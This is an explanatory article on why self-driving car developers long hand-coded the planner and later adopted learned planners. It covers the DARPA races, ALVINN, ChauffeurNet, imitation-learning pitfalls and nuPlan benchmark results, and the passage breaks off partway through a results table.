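# Why developers of self-driving cars kept machine learning out of the planner, and why they changed course

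## What does a driving planner do, and what does it mean to learn one?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. Researchers have worked on such cars since the 1980s. The software has to identify what is on the road around the car and decide where the car goes next. The planner is the part that makes this decision, choosing the path and speed the car will follow over the next few seconds. For most of the field's history, developers used machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples, to detect what was on the road, and wrote the planner by hand. Most of them have since let a neural network (a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data) propose the path.

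More depends on the planner when no person is supervising it. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car can steer and control its speed, but a person must supervise at all times. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system drives alone within its operating domain, and nobody has to be ready to step in. The operating domain, which the industry calls the "operational design domain", is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which developers design a system to drive. The planner can be hand-coded or learned at either level.

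### One decision, from sensors to steering

Suppose a car has to turn left at the next traffic light, and there is already a long queue in the turning lane. In a modular system, which is divided into parts with defined jobs, the decision about when to join the queue passes through perception, prediction, planning and control.

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software reduces their output to a short description of the scene. An early example is Boss, the Chevrolet Tahoe with which Carnegie Mellon University and its industrial partners won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the US defence research agency DARPA held in a mock town. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that Boss's perception system passed on a map of fixed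 obstacles, a list of moving vehicles, and Boss's position relative to the road. For the left turn, the list of vehicles might hold a dozen queuing cars, each as a box with a position, a speed and a heading.

Information that does not fit the format, such as a driver's wave or front wheels already turned towards the next lane, is lost at this point. *Technical Speaking* (Hu, 2025), an engineer's account from the driverless-car developer Motional, lists this loss among the drawbacks of modular systems, along with small perception errors that compound through prediction into planning. Hu also acknowledges that a narrow interface has the benefit of being readable by engineers. If the car does something odd, they can check whether a box was in the wrong place or the planner misused a correct one.

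Prediction estimates where each box will be over the next several seconds. The estimate can be crude. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces PDM-Closed, a research planner that assumes everything keeps its present speed and direction for eight seconds.

Planning comes next. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) splits it into mission, behavioural and motion planning. Mission planning picks the streets, behavioural planning picks the manoeuvre and applies the traffic rules, and motion planning works out the exact movement. The argument over machine learning is about the last two. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a list of points with a time attached to each. The planner that the Chinese technology company Baidu wrote for its Apollo driving platform produces trajectories that reach at least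 eight seconds or 200 metres ahead, according to Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018) in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*.

Control turns the points into pedal and steering commands. It compares the car's actual speed and steering angle with the desired ones and corrects the difference. The whole loop then runs again on new sensor data. On Junior, the Stanford car that came second in the Urban Challenge, new sensor data took about 300 milliseconds to affect the steering and brakes (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008, *Junior*).

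### How engineers write a planner by hand

A hand-coded planner makes decisions using rules, cost functions and search procedures that engineers have written. Many start with a state machine, which is a fixed list of driving situations with rules for moving between them. Junior's had 13 states, including ordinary forward driving, waiting at a stop sign, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. One, named STOP_FOR_CHEATERS, covered other cars that moved out of turn at a four-way stop. The current state narrows the problem the software has to solve. At a stop sign it mostly has to work out whose turn it is, while in forward driving it has to find a path.

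For that it generates candidates. Boss's planner placed a row of target points a fixed distance down the lane, at various offsets from the centreline, and computed two paths to each, one gentle and one that began with a sharp turn. PDM-Closed is simpler. It combines five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) with three positions in the lane (the centre, and a metre to either side), which makes 15 candidates. A car-following formula more than twenty years old sets the acceleration in each:

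$$\text{acceleration} = A \times \big[\,1 - (v/V)^{\delta} - (m/d)^{2}\,\big]$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *V* the target speed, *d* the distance to the vehicle in front, *m* a safety margin and *A* the acceleration limit. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration tails off near the target speed. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car speeds up until it reaches *V*. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term equals one and the car stops accelerating. Engineers pick the constants. PDM-Closed then simulates four seconds of each candidate, scores it for rule-following, progress and comfort, and takes the best. If even the best would hit something within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop instead.

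The scoring holds most of the judgement. Planners often express it as a cost to minimise, and the one that Fan and colleagues give for choosing a path within a lane has three parts:

$$C_{total} = C_{smooth} + C_{obs} + C_{guidance}$$

The smoothness part is a weighted sum of how far the path's heading departs from the lane's, how sharply the path bends, and how abruptly the bend changes. The obstacle part is zero beyond a set distance from an obstacle, rises as the path gets closer, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. The guidance part grows with the square of the distance from an ideal line, usually the middle of the lane. Apollo's planner finds the best path for each lane separately, then compares the lanes by cost and by safety rules.

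A toy example shows how much the planner's choice depends on the weights. In it, the left-turning car has three candidates: join the queue now, 60 metres before the planned lane change; carry on and merge at the planned point; or miss the turn and go round the block. The cost of each is the seconds of delay, plus *w* times the metres driven outside the planned lane, plus twice the number of metres by which the gap to the nearest car falls short of the desired gap.

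| Candidate | Delay (s) | Outside planned lane (m) | Gap shortfall (m) | Cost at *w* = 0.2 | Cost at *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the queue early | 6 | 60 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Merge at the set point | 10 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Miss the turn | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

With *w* at 0.2, the car stays in its lane until the merge point. At 0.1, it joins the queue early (the behaviour changes at about 0.13). But the same weight applies on every other street. When the car is behind a slow van, for example, passing might save eight seconds but take 60 metres in the next lane. The penalty for staying behind the van is then 8, while the penalty for passing is 12 at the old weight and 6 at the new one. The engineer who lowered the weight to fix the left turn has therefore also made the car overtake the van.

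Real cost functions have many more terms, and dealing with this kind of side effect is a large part of the work. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers designing new terms or retuning weights for each driving scenario, which is very expensive and produces results that carry over poorly to new places. The researchers were presenting a learned planner as the remedy, so they had a reason to emphasize the expense.

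### A queue that shifts early

The left-turn scene comes from a 2025 Tech Brew interview in which Balajee Kannan, vice-president of autonomy at Motional, explained why the company was replacing its rule-based planner. Kannan said such a planner aims for exactly the same spot within a small window and will "get stuck a lot more" if other cars fill that window. A learned planner can pick up how human drivers shift lanes along with a line of cars ahead of them.

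Boss's lane-change rules show why a planner like this waits. The software treated the distance needed for a lane change as a constant, set to 12 metres on race day. It calculated how much road remained before the change had to be complete, then checked whether Boss could merge ahead of or behind each vehicle in the target lane with one vehicle length of space for every 10 mph of speed. In traffic moving at 20 mph, a five-metre car would need ten metres in front and ten behind, or a 25-metre gap including the car itself. A tight queue may never have a gap that large. The merge rules also consider only the spacing and speed of individual vehicles, so they don't take into account that six cars ahead have all begun to drift left.

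Hand-written rules can also produce early merging, as they did in Junior in 2007. Junior's route planner assumed that a lane change might fail, and could put the chance of success at any given spot as low as 10 per cent. Leaving the change to the last moment therefore carried a high expected cost, so Junior tended to change lanes at the earliest opportunity. Kannan's point still holds in a weaker form, since somebody has to anticipate the situation or at least choose costs that happen to suit it.

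### How a network learns to produce a path

In a learned planner, a neural network trained on driving data or in simulation makes the decisions. ChauffeurNet, a research planner from Waymo (formerly Google's self-driving car project), is a clear example because everything around it stayed modular, with a separate perception system supplying its input and a separate controller carrying out its output. The paper *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes the input as a stack of top-down images showing the lanes and kerbs, traffic light states, speed limits, the intended route, the recent positions of other road users as boxes, and the car's own position and recent track. From these, the network produces the next point on the car's path, takes that point into account in producing the one after, and repeats this until it has a whole trajectory with headings and speeds.

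Nobody tells the network when to merge. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples of human driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel without a break, and each example pairs a scene with the path the human then took. This is imitation learning. Training measures how far the network's path lies from the human's, adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference, and repeats. Vitelli and colleagues use a version of the measure, known as a loss, that adds up three things at every time step *t*:

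$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t} \big(\text{path error}_t + \alpha \times \text{curvature}_t + \beta \times \text{jerk}_t\big)$$

The path error is the difference between the network's predicted position and heading at time *t* and the human driver's. The other two terms penalise sharp curvature and jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel as jolts. Engineers choose α and β, so a learned planner has hand-set weights too, but they are used only in training, not on the road. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. Hu writes that Motional does this with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Engineers have to write those rewards too.

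In the left-turn example, the network's input shows a route that bends left at the light and a line of boxes marking other cars, the first of which are already in the turning lane. If the recordings contain enough drivers who followed a line like that, the path with the smallest training error also moves left early. Engineers don't specify a merge point, but they also have no line of code they can read to learn why the car moved over, or to predict what it would do if the line were a row of parked cars.

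Whether a given network picks up the habit has to be tested, and one comparison goes against Kannan. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) plotted the 15 candidate paths that each planner generated in a scene that required several lane changes in a row. None of the four learned methods proposed a lane change. The hand-coded planner did, because its designers had started with PDM-Closed, which never changes lanes, and added candidates for every lane along the route. This is a single scene, which Distelzweig and colleagues chose to illustrate their own planner. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a network trained on human driving has learned any particular thing that humans do.

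### What "end-to-end" describes

A claim that a car "drives with AI" may mean only that its perception uses learning. In its early years Waymo relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A car can have all of these and still use a hand-coded planner. The claim may also mean that the planner itself is a neural network, as ChauffeurNet was, while perception remains separate.

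End-to-end training corrects the whole network, from the driving decision back to the sensor input. When the network's path differs from the human's, the training procedure calculates how each internal number contributed to the error and adjusts it. Perception then learns to keep whatever improves the driving, which might include the angle of a front wheel. Perception that developers train separately learns from labelled objects instead, and a correctly placed box gets the full score whether or not the network also detects the wheel's angle. A typical hand-written rule blocks the corrections. If the rule is to merge when the gap exceeds ten metres, a slightly different gap measurement usually doesn't change the decision, so the procedure can't calculate which way to adjust the measurement. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing the cost function in a smoother form. DIPP, a planner that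 Distelzweig and colleagues tested, weighs speed limits, comfort, traffic rules and collision distance in a component that corrections can pass through.

Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of AI foundations, said in a March 2025 interview that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy and not an architecture, as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said. Bansal and colleagues had similarly noted in 2018 that a readable layer between perception and planning does not rule out optimising the whole chain together. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes its own system as one of this mixed kind, with components that exchange recognisable objects and road features while training corrections pass back through all of them.

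In everyday usage, "end-to-end" has a looser meaning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) applies "pure end-to-end" to a model that takes in raw pixels and directly outputs steering commands, and Axios uses "end-to-end" in much the same way. "Single-network system" is a more exact name for that design. The distinction matters because engineers checking the car's behaviour can examine what passes between modules with readable outputs, however those modules were trained, whereas a single network may not have any readable intermediate outputs.

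## How did hand-coded planners become the norm?

The single-network design is older than the hand-coded planners that most companies went on to build. In 1988, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) turned camera images into steering directions for a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with only 29 units between its input and its output. The input was a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one unit that indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than the ground beside it. Each of the 45 output units stood for a different turn, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the turn whose unit responded most strongly.

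Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, because collecting enough real ones would have been difficult. ALVINN then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. Carnegie Mellon's conventional vision software had recently driven the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, though on a faster computer. But ALVINN's training took half an hour, while the conventional software had needed "many months" of development and tuning.

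Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned to copy a person's steering while that person drove the van at about 4 mph for five minutes. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the driving alone gave the network no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and paired every shifted image with a corrected steering direction. This version reached 20 mph, the van's top speed, on roads ranging from a dirt track to a two-lane highway. VisionBib's bibliography page *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* records 55 mph in light highway traffic, which must have been with a version on another vehicle.

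ALVINN did very little planning, however. The 1989 report lists stopping for obstacles or finding a path around them as future work. Runs with the later version ended at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection. Pomerleau, ALVINN's inventor, was adding separate "symbolic" modules to decide which way to turn and when to stop, so even he did not expect the network to make those decisions.

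Pomerleau gave up ALVINN soon afterwards. Todd Jochem, then his PhD student, recalls in Crowe and Jochem (2015), *Back to the Future*, that by late 1994 Pomerleau thought slow training and limited performance would stop ALVINN from coping with all roads, weather and light. In about four months he built a replacement, RALPH. Pomerleau (1995), in *RALPH*, divides steering into three designed steps: sample the image, work out the road's curvature, and work out how far the vehicle is from the lane's centre. In the summer of 1995, RALPH steered a minivan for 98.2 per cent of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States. Jochem gives only engineering reasons for the switch, and doesn't mention safety or any difficulty in explaining what the network did.

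### The DARPA races

Besides holding races, DARPA paid for research on learned driving. In 2003 it funded DAVE, a six-month project in which a convolutional network (a neural network suited to images) learned to steer a 50-centimetre radio-controlled car from recordings of a human operator. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the car could cross a cluttered building site for tens of metres, but tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. In complex surroundings the car crashed about every 20 metres. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), whose authors include two of DAVE's builders, says this was not reliable enough to replace modular designs. DARPA still thought the result good enough to justify LAGR, a four-year programme that encouraged teams to use as much learning as possible.

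DARPA held its races for driverless vehicles during the same period as this work. No vehicle got beyond about seven miles in the first desert race in 2004, and Stanford's car Stanley won the second in 2005. The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic, with eleven driverless vehicles and about 50 human-driven ones sharing a closed air force base. The driverless vehicles had to follow California's traffic rules for 85 kilometres. DARPA supplied a digital map with lanes, stop signs and checkpoints.

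This task suited hand-written code. The rules were already written down, the roads were described in a file, and there was little driving data to learn from. The team behind Boss, the winning car from Carnegie Mellon, tested it over more than 1,500 kilometres in the first three weeks of October 2007. At Boss's average race speed, that is about 67 hours, and the data recorded the software's driving rather than a human's.

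At a four-way stop, Boss used arrival times to decide whose turn it was. Urmson and colleagues describe a zone around each stop line, reaching three metres back along the lane. A vehicle counted as having arrived when its front bumper entered the zone, and Boss went when its own arrival time was the earliest. To make Boss give way to the right, the engineers shifted the arrival times of cars on that side slightly earlier and those of cars on the left slightly later. They reported that a shift of half a second "worked well".

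Crossing moving traffic took a calculation:

$$T_{required} = T_{action} + T_{delay} + T_{spacing}$$

The first term is the time Boss needed to clear the intersection from a standstill, the second is the longest lag in its system, and the third is a safety gap between vehicles. If these are 4, 0.5 and 1 seconds, Boss needs 5.5 seconds, and a car 60 metres away approaching at 10 metres per second leaves it 6 seconds. Boss used a pessimistic figure for the other car's speed, the measured speed plus one standard deviation. It also waited until the gap had continuously appeared large enough for one second, in case the sensors had briefly lost track of a vehicle.

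Junior, Stanford's runner-up, worked out the cost of reaching the next checkpoint from every point on the map. Montemerlo and colleagues give the rule as

$$V(x) = \min_u \Big[ c(x,u) + \sum_y p(y \mid x,u)\, V(y) \Big]$$

Here *V(x)* is the cost of getting to the checkpoint from place *x*, and *c(x,u)* is the cost of taking action *u* there, usually the time it takes. The sum covers the places *y* where the car might end up, each weighted by its probability *p*. This weighting let Junior account for lane changes that might fail. Engineers added a time penalty for left turns across traffic, so Junior sometimes took a slight detour to avoid one. On the road, the planner simulated several paths side by side, added each path's driving time to the value of *V* at its end, and chose the path with the lowest total.

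Engineers gave both cars rules in advance for getting unstuck. If Boss made less than 10 metres of progress in 90 seconds, it tried progressively riskier manoeuvres. As a last resort, Junior stopped obeying traffic rules and searched for any path to a nearby GPS point.

Six vehicles finished, and Boss beat Junior by about 19 minutes, but Boss made mistakes. At one stop line it failed to pull forward after the car ahead left, then waited, made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 kilometres. The team traced this to a planner check that was still using an old list of vehicle positions. In the qualifying rounds, Boss had stopped for about 20 seconds because somebody had drawn the inner lanes wrongly on its map, which made it predict that other cars were coming into its lane. Engineers could find causes this specific because each step in the software produced values they could read. They also kept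 a playbook of more than 250 driving situations to check that a change had not broken something else. The claim that hand-coded planners are easier to debug therefore has support from 2007 as well as from developers' later statements.

In their lessons from the race, Urmson and colleagues call the validation of urban driving systems "an unsolved problem", but note that engineers can prove a planning algorithm correct and complete because it doesn't interact directly with the outside world. Such a proof would cover only what the algorithm does with its inputs, and those can be wrong. Boss once swerved almost into a wall because perception had misjudged the angle of an oncoming vehicle. The point about proof is close to the modern safety argument for hand-coded planners, but in the 2008 paper they make it while discussing what remained to be done after the race. They also expected their own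 scenario tests to be insufficient for a commercial car.

### From the race to Google

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and hired from both winning teams. Eight of the roughly 15 people on the project had ties to Carnegie Mellon (Carnegie Mellon University, 2010). Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's racing effort, ran the project. Chris Urmson came from the Boss team and Michael Montemerlo from the Junior team. Dmitri Dolgov, who also worked on Junior, is now co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project. The cars used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss, and by October 2010 they had driven more than 140,000 miles with little human help.

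It is harder to say how much of the cars' design Google reused. Urmson, in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, writes that Google's technology built on "many of the themes" of the DARPA races, and lists detailed maps and a mix of lidar, cameras and radar. This doesn't show that Google reused either car's planning code. But the people building Google's system had just made hand-coded planners work in traffic, and other companies also hired from the races. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on work at the British start-up Wayve, states that the vast majority of self-driving companies chose modular systems with hand-coded, rule-based planning. Wayve competes with those companies, but they mostly agree with this description.

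### Deep learning reaches perception first

After 2012, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rapidly took over image recognition. Bojarski and colleagues credit large collections of labelled images and the graphics processors that made training fast. Self-driving developers could apply both to perception almost at once. People can recognise a pedestrian but can't write down how they do it, so hand-written detectors had never worked very well. But engineers could start from the driving handbook when they wrote rules for who goes first at a stop sign.

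Another argument against using a single network was the amount of data it would need. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argues that the number of examples needed just to test such a system grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the highest error rate allowed. If the system may fail once in ten million cases, testing it takes something like ten million examples, and training it would probably take several orders of magnitude more.

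Splitting the task can reduce the number of training examples needed. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 100,000 shows a vehicle so close that the car must brake, while every second image shows a vehicle somewhere. In 100,000 images, a network that learns braking directly has one useful positive example, while a network that only detects vehicles has 50,000. A short second module can then respond to the vehicles in dangerous positions. The reduction depends on the detector working as well on the rare, close vehicles as on the common ones, and on the second module being right. Mobileye also had a commercial interest in this argument, since it sold camera-based perception. Still, the argument dates from the time, and it is partly about safety because it concerns how much evidence is needed to trust the system.

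### NVIDIA and Wayve

NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors, instead trained a neural network to steer. In 2015 it hired two of DAVE's builders, and the network they described the next year turned the image from one front camera into a steering command. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid writing a collection of "if, then, else" rules. They trained the network on recordings of human driving, of which they had collected about 72 hours by March 2016. They used shifted and rotated images to teach it to recover from mistakes, much as Pomerleau had done.

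On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, a person took over about once every five minutes. The 98 per cent excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed. The network steered far better than ALVINN, but it did not attempt most of the decisions that Boss and Junior had made in 2007, so it could not yet compete with a planner built for city driving.

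The system could also be fragile. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas, the team trained the network on recordings of the course made in rainy weather. The car drove worse once the sun came out, and failed to keep its lane after the fencing and banners around the track changed. Retraining on the spot fixed both problems. By mid-2020 the system averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers, with one camera and no map. Its developers then recommended it as one component in a larger system and accepted that high performance comes "at the price of fine-grained explainability".

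Wayve made learned driving its whole business. According to Understanding AI, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the company's first pitch to investors in 2017 was about the "classical robotics approach" of breaking driving into parts and largely hand-engineering them. Wayve proposed to learn the task instead. Its first published system, in 2019, used reinforcement learning to follow a lane on quiet country roads. A year later Wayve had a network that imitated human drivers on complex urban streets and took a route map as an extra input. Few companies had built their whole business on learning to drive from humans, but the thesis on Wayve's work overstates this by calling it the company's "unique approach". NVIDIA's network and Waymo's ChauffeurNet had also learned from human drivers.

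### Reasons supplied later

Many of the reasons now given come from the 2020s, when developers had products to defend. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in 2025 that Tesla had used a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". He was explaining why Tesla had abandoned that approach, so he had little reason to exaggerate its advantages, and the Boss team's bug reports support his claim. Understanding AI adds that a company has to be able to prove that its system is safe, which is difficult if the system is a black box. But this comes from an account of Waymo's current system, so it doesn't show that Google chose its first planner for this reason.

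Waymo's early team surely cared about safety, but it probably didn't pick its planner to meet a particular standard of proof, because it had not yet settled on a product. In October 2010 Urmson said it was too soon to know whether the technology would reach the market as a fully robotic car, an accident-avoidance system or something else. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, only came out in 2011. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, nonetheless told Axios in 2026 that "demonstrably safe AI" had been the goal from the start.

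On the evidence from the time, hand-coding the planner was mainly an engineering choice, and the safety case for it developed gradually afterwards. Supporters of learned planners say instead that the industry simply kept what it had inherited. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, by Hawke, E and colleagues at Wayve (2021), describes current technology as "rooted in decisions made a decade ago". This is plausible, since people moved from the races to Google, but it leaves out how poor the alternative was when those decisions were made, with DAVE crashing every 20 metres.

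### How complete was the exclusion?

Stanley, the car that won the second desert race in 2005, already used some machine learning to choose its speed, which is part of what a planner decides. It used a learned model of "bumpiness" to detect rough ground and slow down, and learned vision let it drive faster than its lidar alone would have allowed.

Machine learning spread to prediction next. By 2014, according to Urmson, Google was using it and hundreds of thousands of miles of driving data to predict what other road users would do. A hand-written rule might make the car yield when a learned model predicts that a cyclist will pull out. An engineer can read that rule, but whether it applies depends on the model's prediction.

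Hand-set constants are less clearly distinct from machine learning. Boss's engineers chose their half-second bias and 12-metre merging distance by experiment, which is also a way of fitting a system to data, though slow and manual. The difference is that each of those numbers had a name and a meaning. A training procedure can also set the weights in a planner's cost function, while engineers still decide what the weights apply to.

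The last step, in which the software compares the possible manoeuvres and commits to one, stayed hand-coded almost everywhere. By 2021 some developers saw this as a failure. In *Autonomy 2.0*, Jain, Del Pero and colleagues (2021), from the self-driving group of the ride-hailing company Lyft, complained that machine learning had succeeded in image recognition, language and decision-making while self-driving technology "has not yet followed the same trend". They blamed too much hand-engineering and a reliance on road tests and expensive fleets. Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet bought the group that year and soon had a learned planner driving in San Francisco.

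## How well did learned planners drive when tested against hand-coded ones?

In 2021 developers still had a good reason to write planners by hand, even though Jain and colleagues blamed hand-engineering for the slow progress of self-driving cars. Learned planners were good at predicting what a human driver would do over the next few seconds, but they often drove badly when they controlled the car.

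Researchers measure these two abilities with different tests. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, and the tester measures how far this path is from the one the human driver took. The planner's choice doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car follows the planner's path, so a bad choice changes the situation the planner faces next.

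### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how far apart the two results can be. Suppose a network that learned from human driving makes a mistake with probability *e* at each decision, as long as the car is in the kind of situation the human drivers got into. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the network would make an average of *eT* mistakes over a drive of *T* decisions. Errors add up this way for an image classifier, because mislabelling one photo doesn't affect which photo it gets next.

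A steering mistake does affect later decisions. It might leave the car half a metre off the lane's centre and pointing at the kerb, where the human drivers almost never were, so the error rate *e* no longer applies. In the worst case, the network then gets every remaining decision wrong. A first mistake at decision *t* costs *T* − *t* + 1 points, and the chance of making the first mistake there is at most *e*. Adding this up over the whole drive gives

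$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) \;=\; e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; eT^2$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100. By the reasoning of ordinary supervised learning, the expected number of wrong decisions is *eT* = 0.1 per drive, or one in ten drives. The closed-loop bound is *eT*² = 10 wrong decisions per drive. (The sum itself is about 5, but it also grows with *T*².) Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

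A real car does better than this worst case if it can recover. If the network needs about ten decisions to get the car back to a familiar position, the total error is roughly 10*eT*, or 1 in this example. But a network learns little about recovery from ordinary recordings, which is why Pomerleau and later NVIDIA added shifted camera images. Ross and Bagnell proposed training in several rounds, with the learner interacting with its surroundings. In a later method called DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner has got into. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this remedy as general but expensive. On a real road, it also requires letting the network control the car while it still drives poorly.

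### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that ordinary imitation doesn't account for what caused the expert's action, so giving the network more information can make it drive worse.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a car whose camera view includes a brake indicator light. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, the light is on in every image but the first. A network that brakes whenever it detects the light therefore matches the driver in 29 of the 30 images. When the network drives by itself, nobody has pressed the pedal, so the light is off and the car doesn't brake for the pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*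 (2025) calls the pedestrian a hidden confounder, a cause of both the braking and the light. Covering the light would force the network to find another cue.

de Haan and colleagues found the effect in standard control tasks as well as in realistic driving settings. Their remedy is to intervene, by letting the network act or by asking the expert, to find out which inputs really matter.

Inputs other than a light can also mislead a network. A network given the car's speed can learn that stopped cars stay stopped, which researchers call the inertia problem. One given its own recent history can learn to repeat its last action, which they call the copycat problem. Researchers have found a separate fix for each problem, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. As of November 2026, nobody had shown that a fix for one also works for the other.

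### ChauffeurNet

Waymo ran into both problems with ChauffeurNet, the learned planner that worked from top-down images. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the network could "cheat" by extrapolating from the car's recent path. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, in which case it would never stop when driving on its own. They therefore removed the past path from half of the training examples and left only the car's current position.

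The recordings came from ordinary driving by experts. Bansal and colleagues removed long stationary stretches. They also removed all highway driving, because the network's input reached only 64 metres ahead. Pure imitation of the remaining 60 days of driving wasn't enough. The network could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, even when there was room to go round.

Bansal and colleagues made two further changes, the first of which was to add synthetic examples to the training data. They took a recorded path, kept its start and end, moved the middle by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original endpoint. They kept the altered paths that hit other cars or left the road, because the real recordings contained no collisions. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real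 ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

The second change was to penalise bad driving directly:

$$\text{loss} = w_{imit} \times (\text{distance from the human's driving}) + w_{env} \times (\text{collisions, leaving the road, and so on})$$

The collision penalty measures how much the car's predicted outline overlaps with those of other road users. The second group also includes penalties for leaving the intended line and for wrongly predicting the road area or the movement of others. In the final version, Bansal and colleagues used what they call "imitation dropout". They set *w*<sub>imit</sub> to zero for a random half of the examples, so for those the network learned only from the second group.

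They tested five versions in closed-loop simulation. In one test, the car had to pass a parked car at four places and five starting speeds. In another, it started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve.

| Version | Training | Passing a parked car (20 runs) | Recovering from a bad start (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never |
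| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | Hit it about half the time | About half |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties for bad driving | Hit it about half the time | About half |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | Hit it about half the time | Always |
| M4 | M2 plus imitation dropout | Hit it in 10% of runs | Always |

All five coped with simple lane-following, stop signs and red lights, so easy tests would not have shown a difference between them. M4's collision rate is hard to interpret as an absolute figure, because at the highest starting speeds there may not have been time to get round the parked car. M3 did better than M4 behind a slow car, where M4 twice tried to overtake and grazed the left edge of the road.

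Bansal and colleagues also tested for causal confusion. They ran M4 in 20 scenes with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly every time. This is good evidence about those two cues, but the tests didn't cover others.

The open-loop test gave the opposite ranking. On 10,000 recorded examples, M0's paths were closer than M4's to the human driver's, although M0 drove much worse and never recovered from a bad start. A team that relied on open-loop error would have picked M0.

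Waymo then put M4 in a real car in place of the existing planner. Bansal and colleagues say it drove smoothly through turns and stop signs, but they don't give the mileage or the number of human takeovers. They also list manoeuvres it couldn't yet handle, including U-turns and some merges at T-junctions, and concede that it was "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches". That concession is more credible because Waymo had a hand-coded planner to compare it with.

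### An old formula beats the networks

Researchers outside self-driving car companies lacked a common test until nuPlan was released. It is a data set and simulator built from about 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities. Each test is a 15-second scene that starts from a recording. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of everything around it, so perception errors don't affect the results.

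nuPlan gives three scores out of 100. The open-loop score compares the planner's eight-second forecast with the human's path. The two closed-loop scores combine progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if nothing changed), and then apply penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or making no progress. A crash usually brings the scene's score to zero. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the tested car is in their way. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula that PDM-Closed also uses.

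Dauner and colleagues ran a range of planners on 1,118 scenes, a selection they called Val14.

| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
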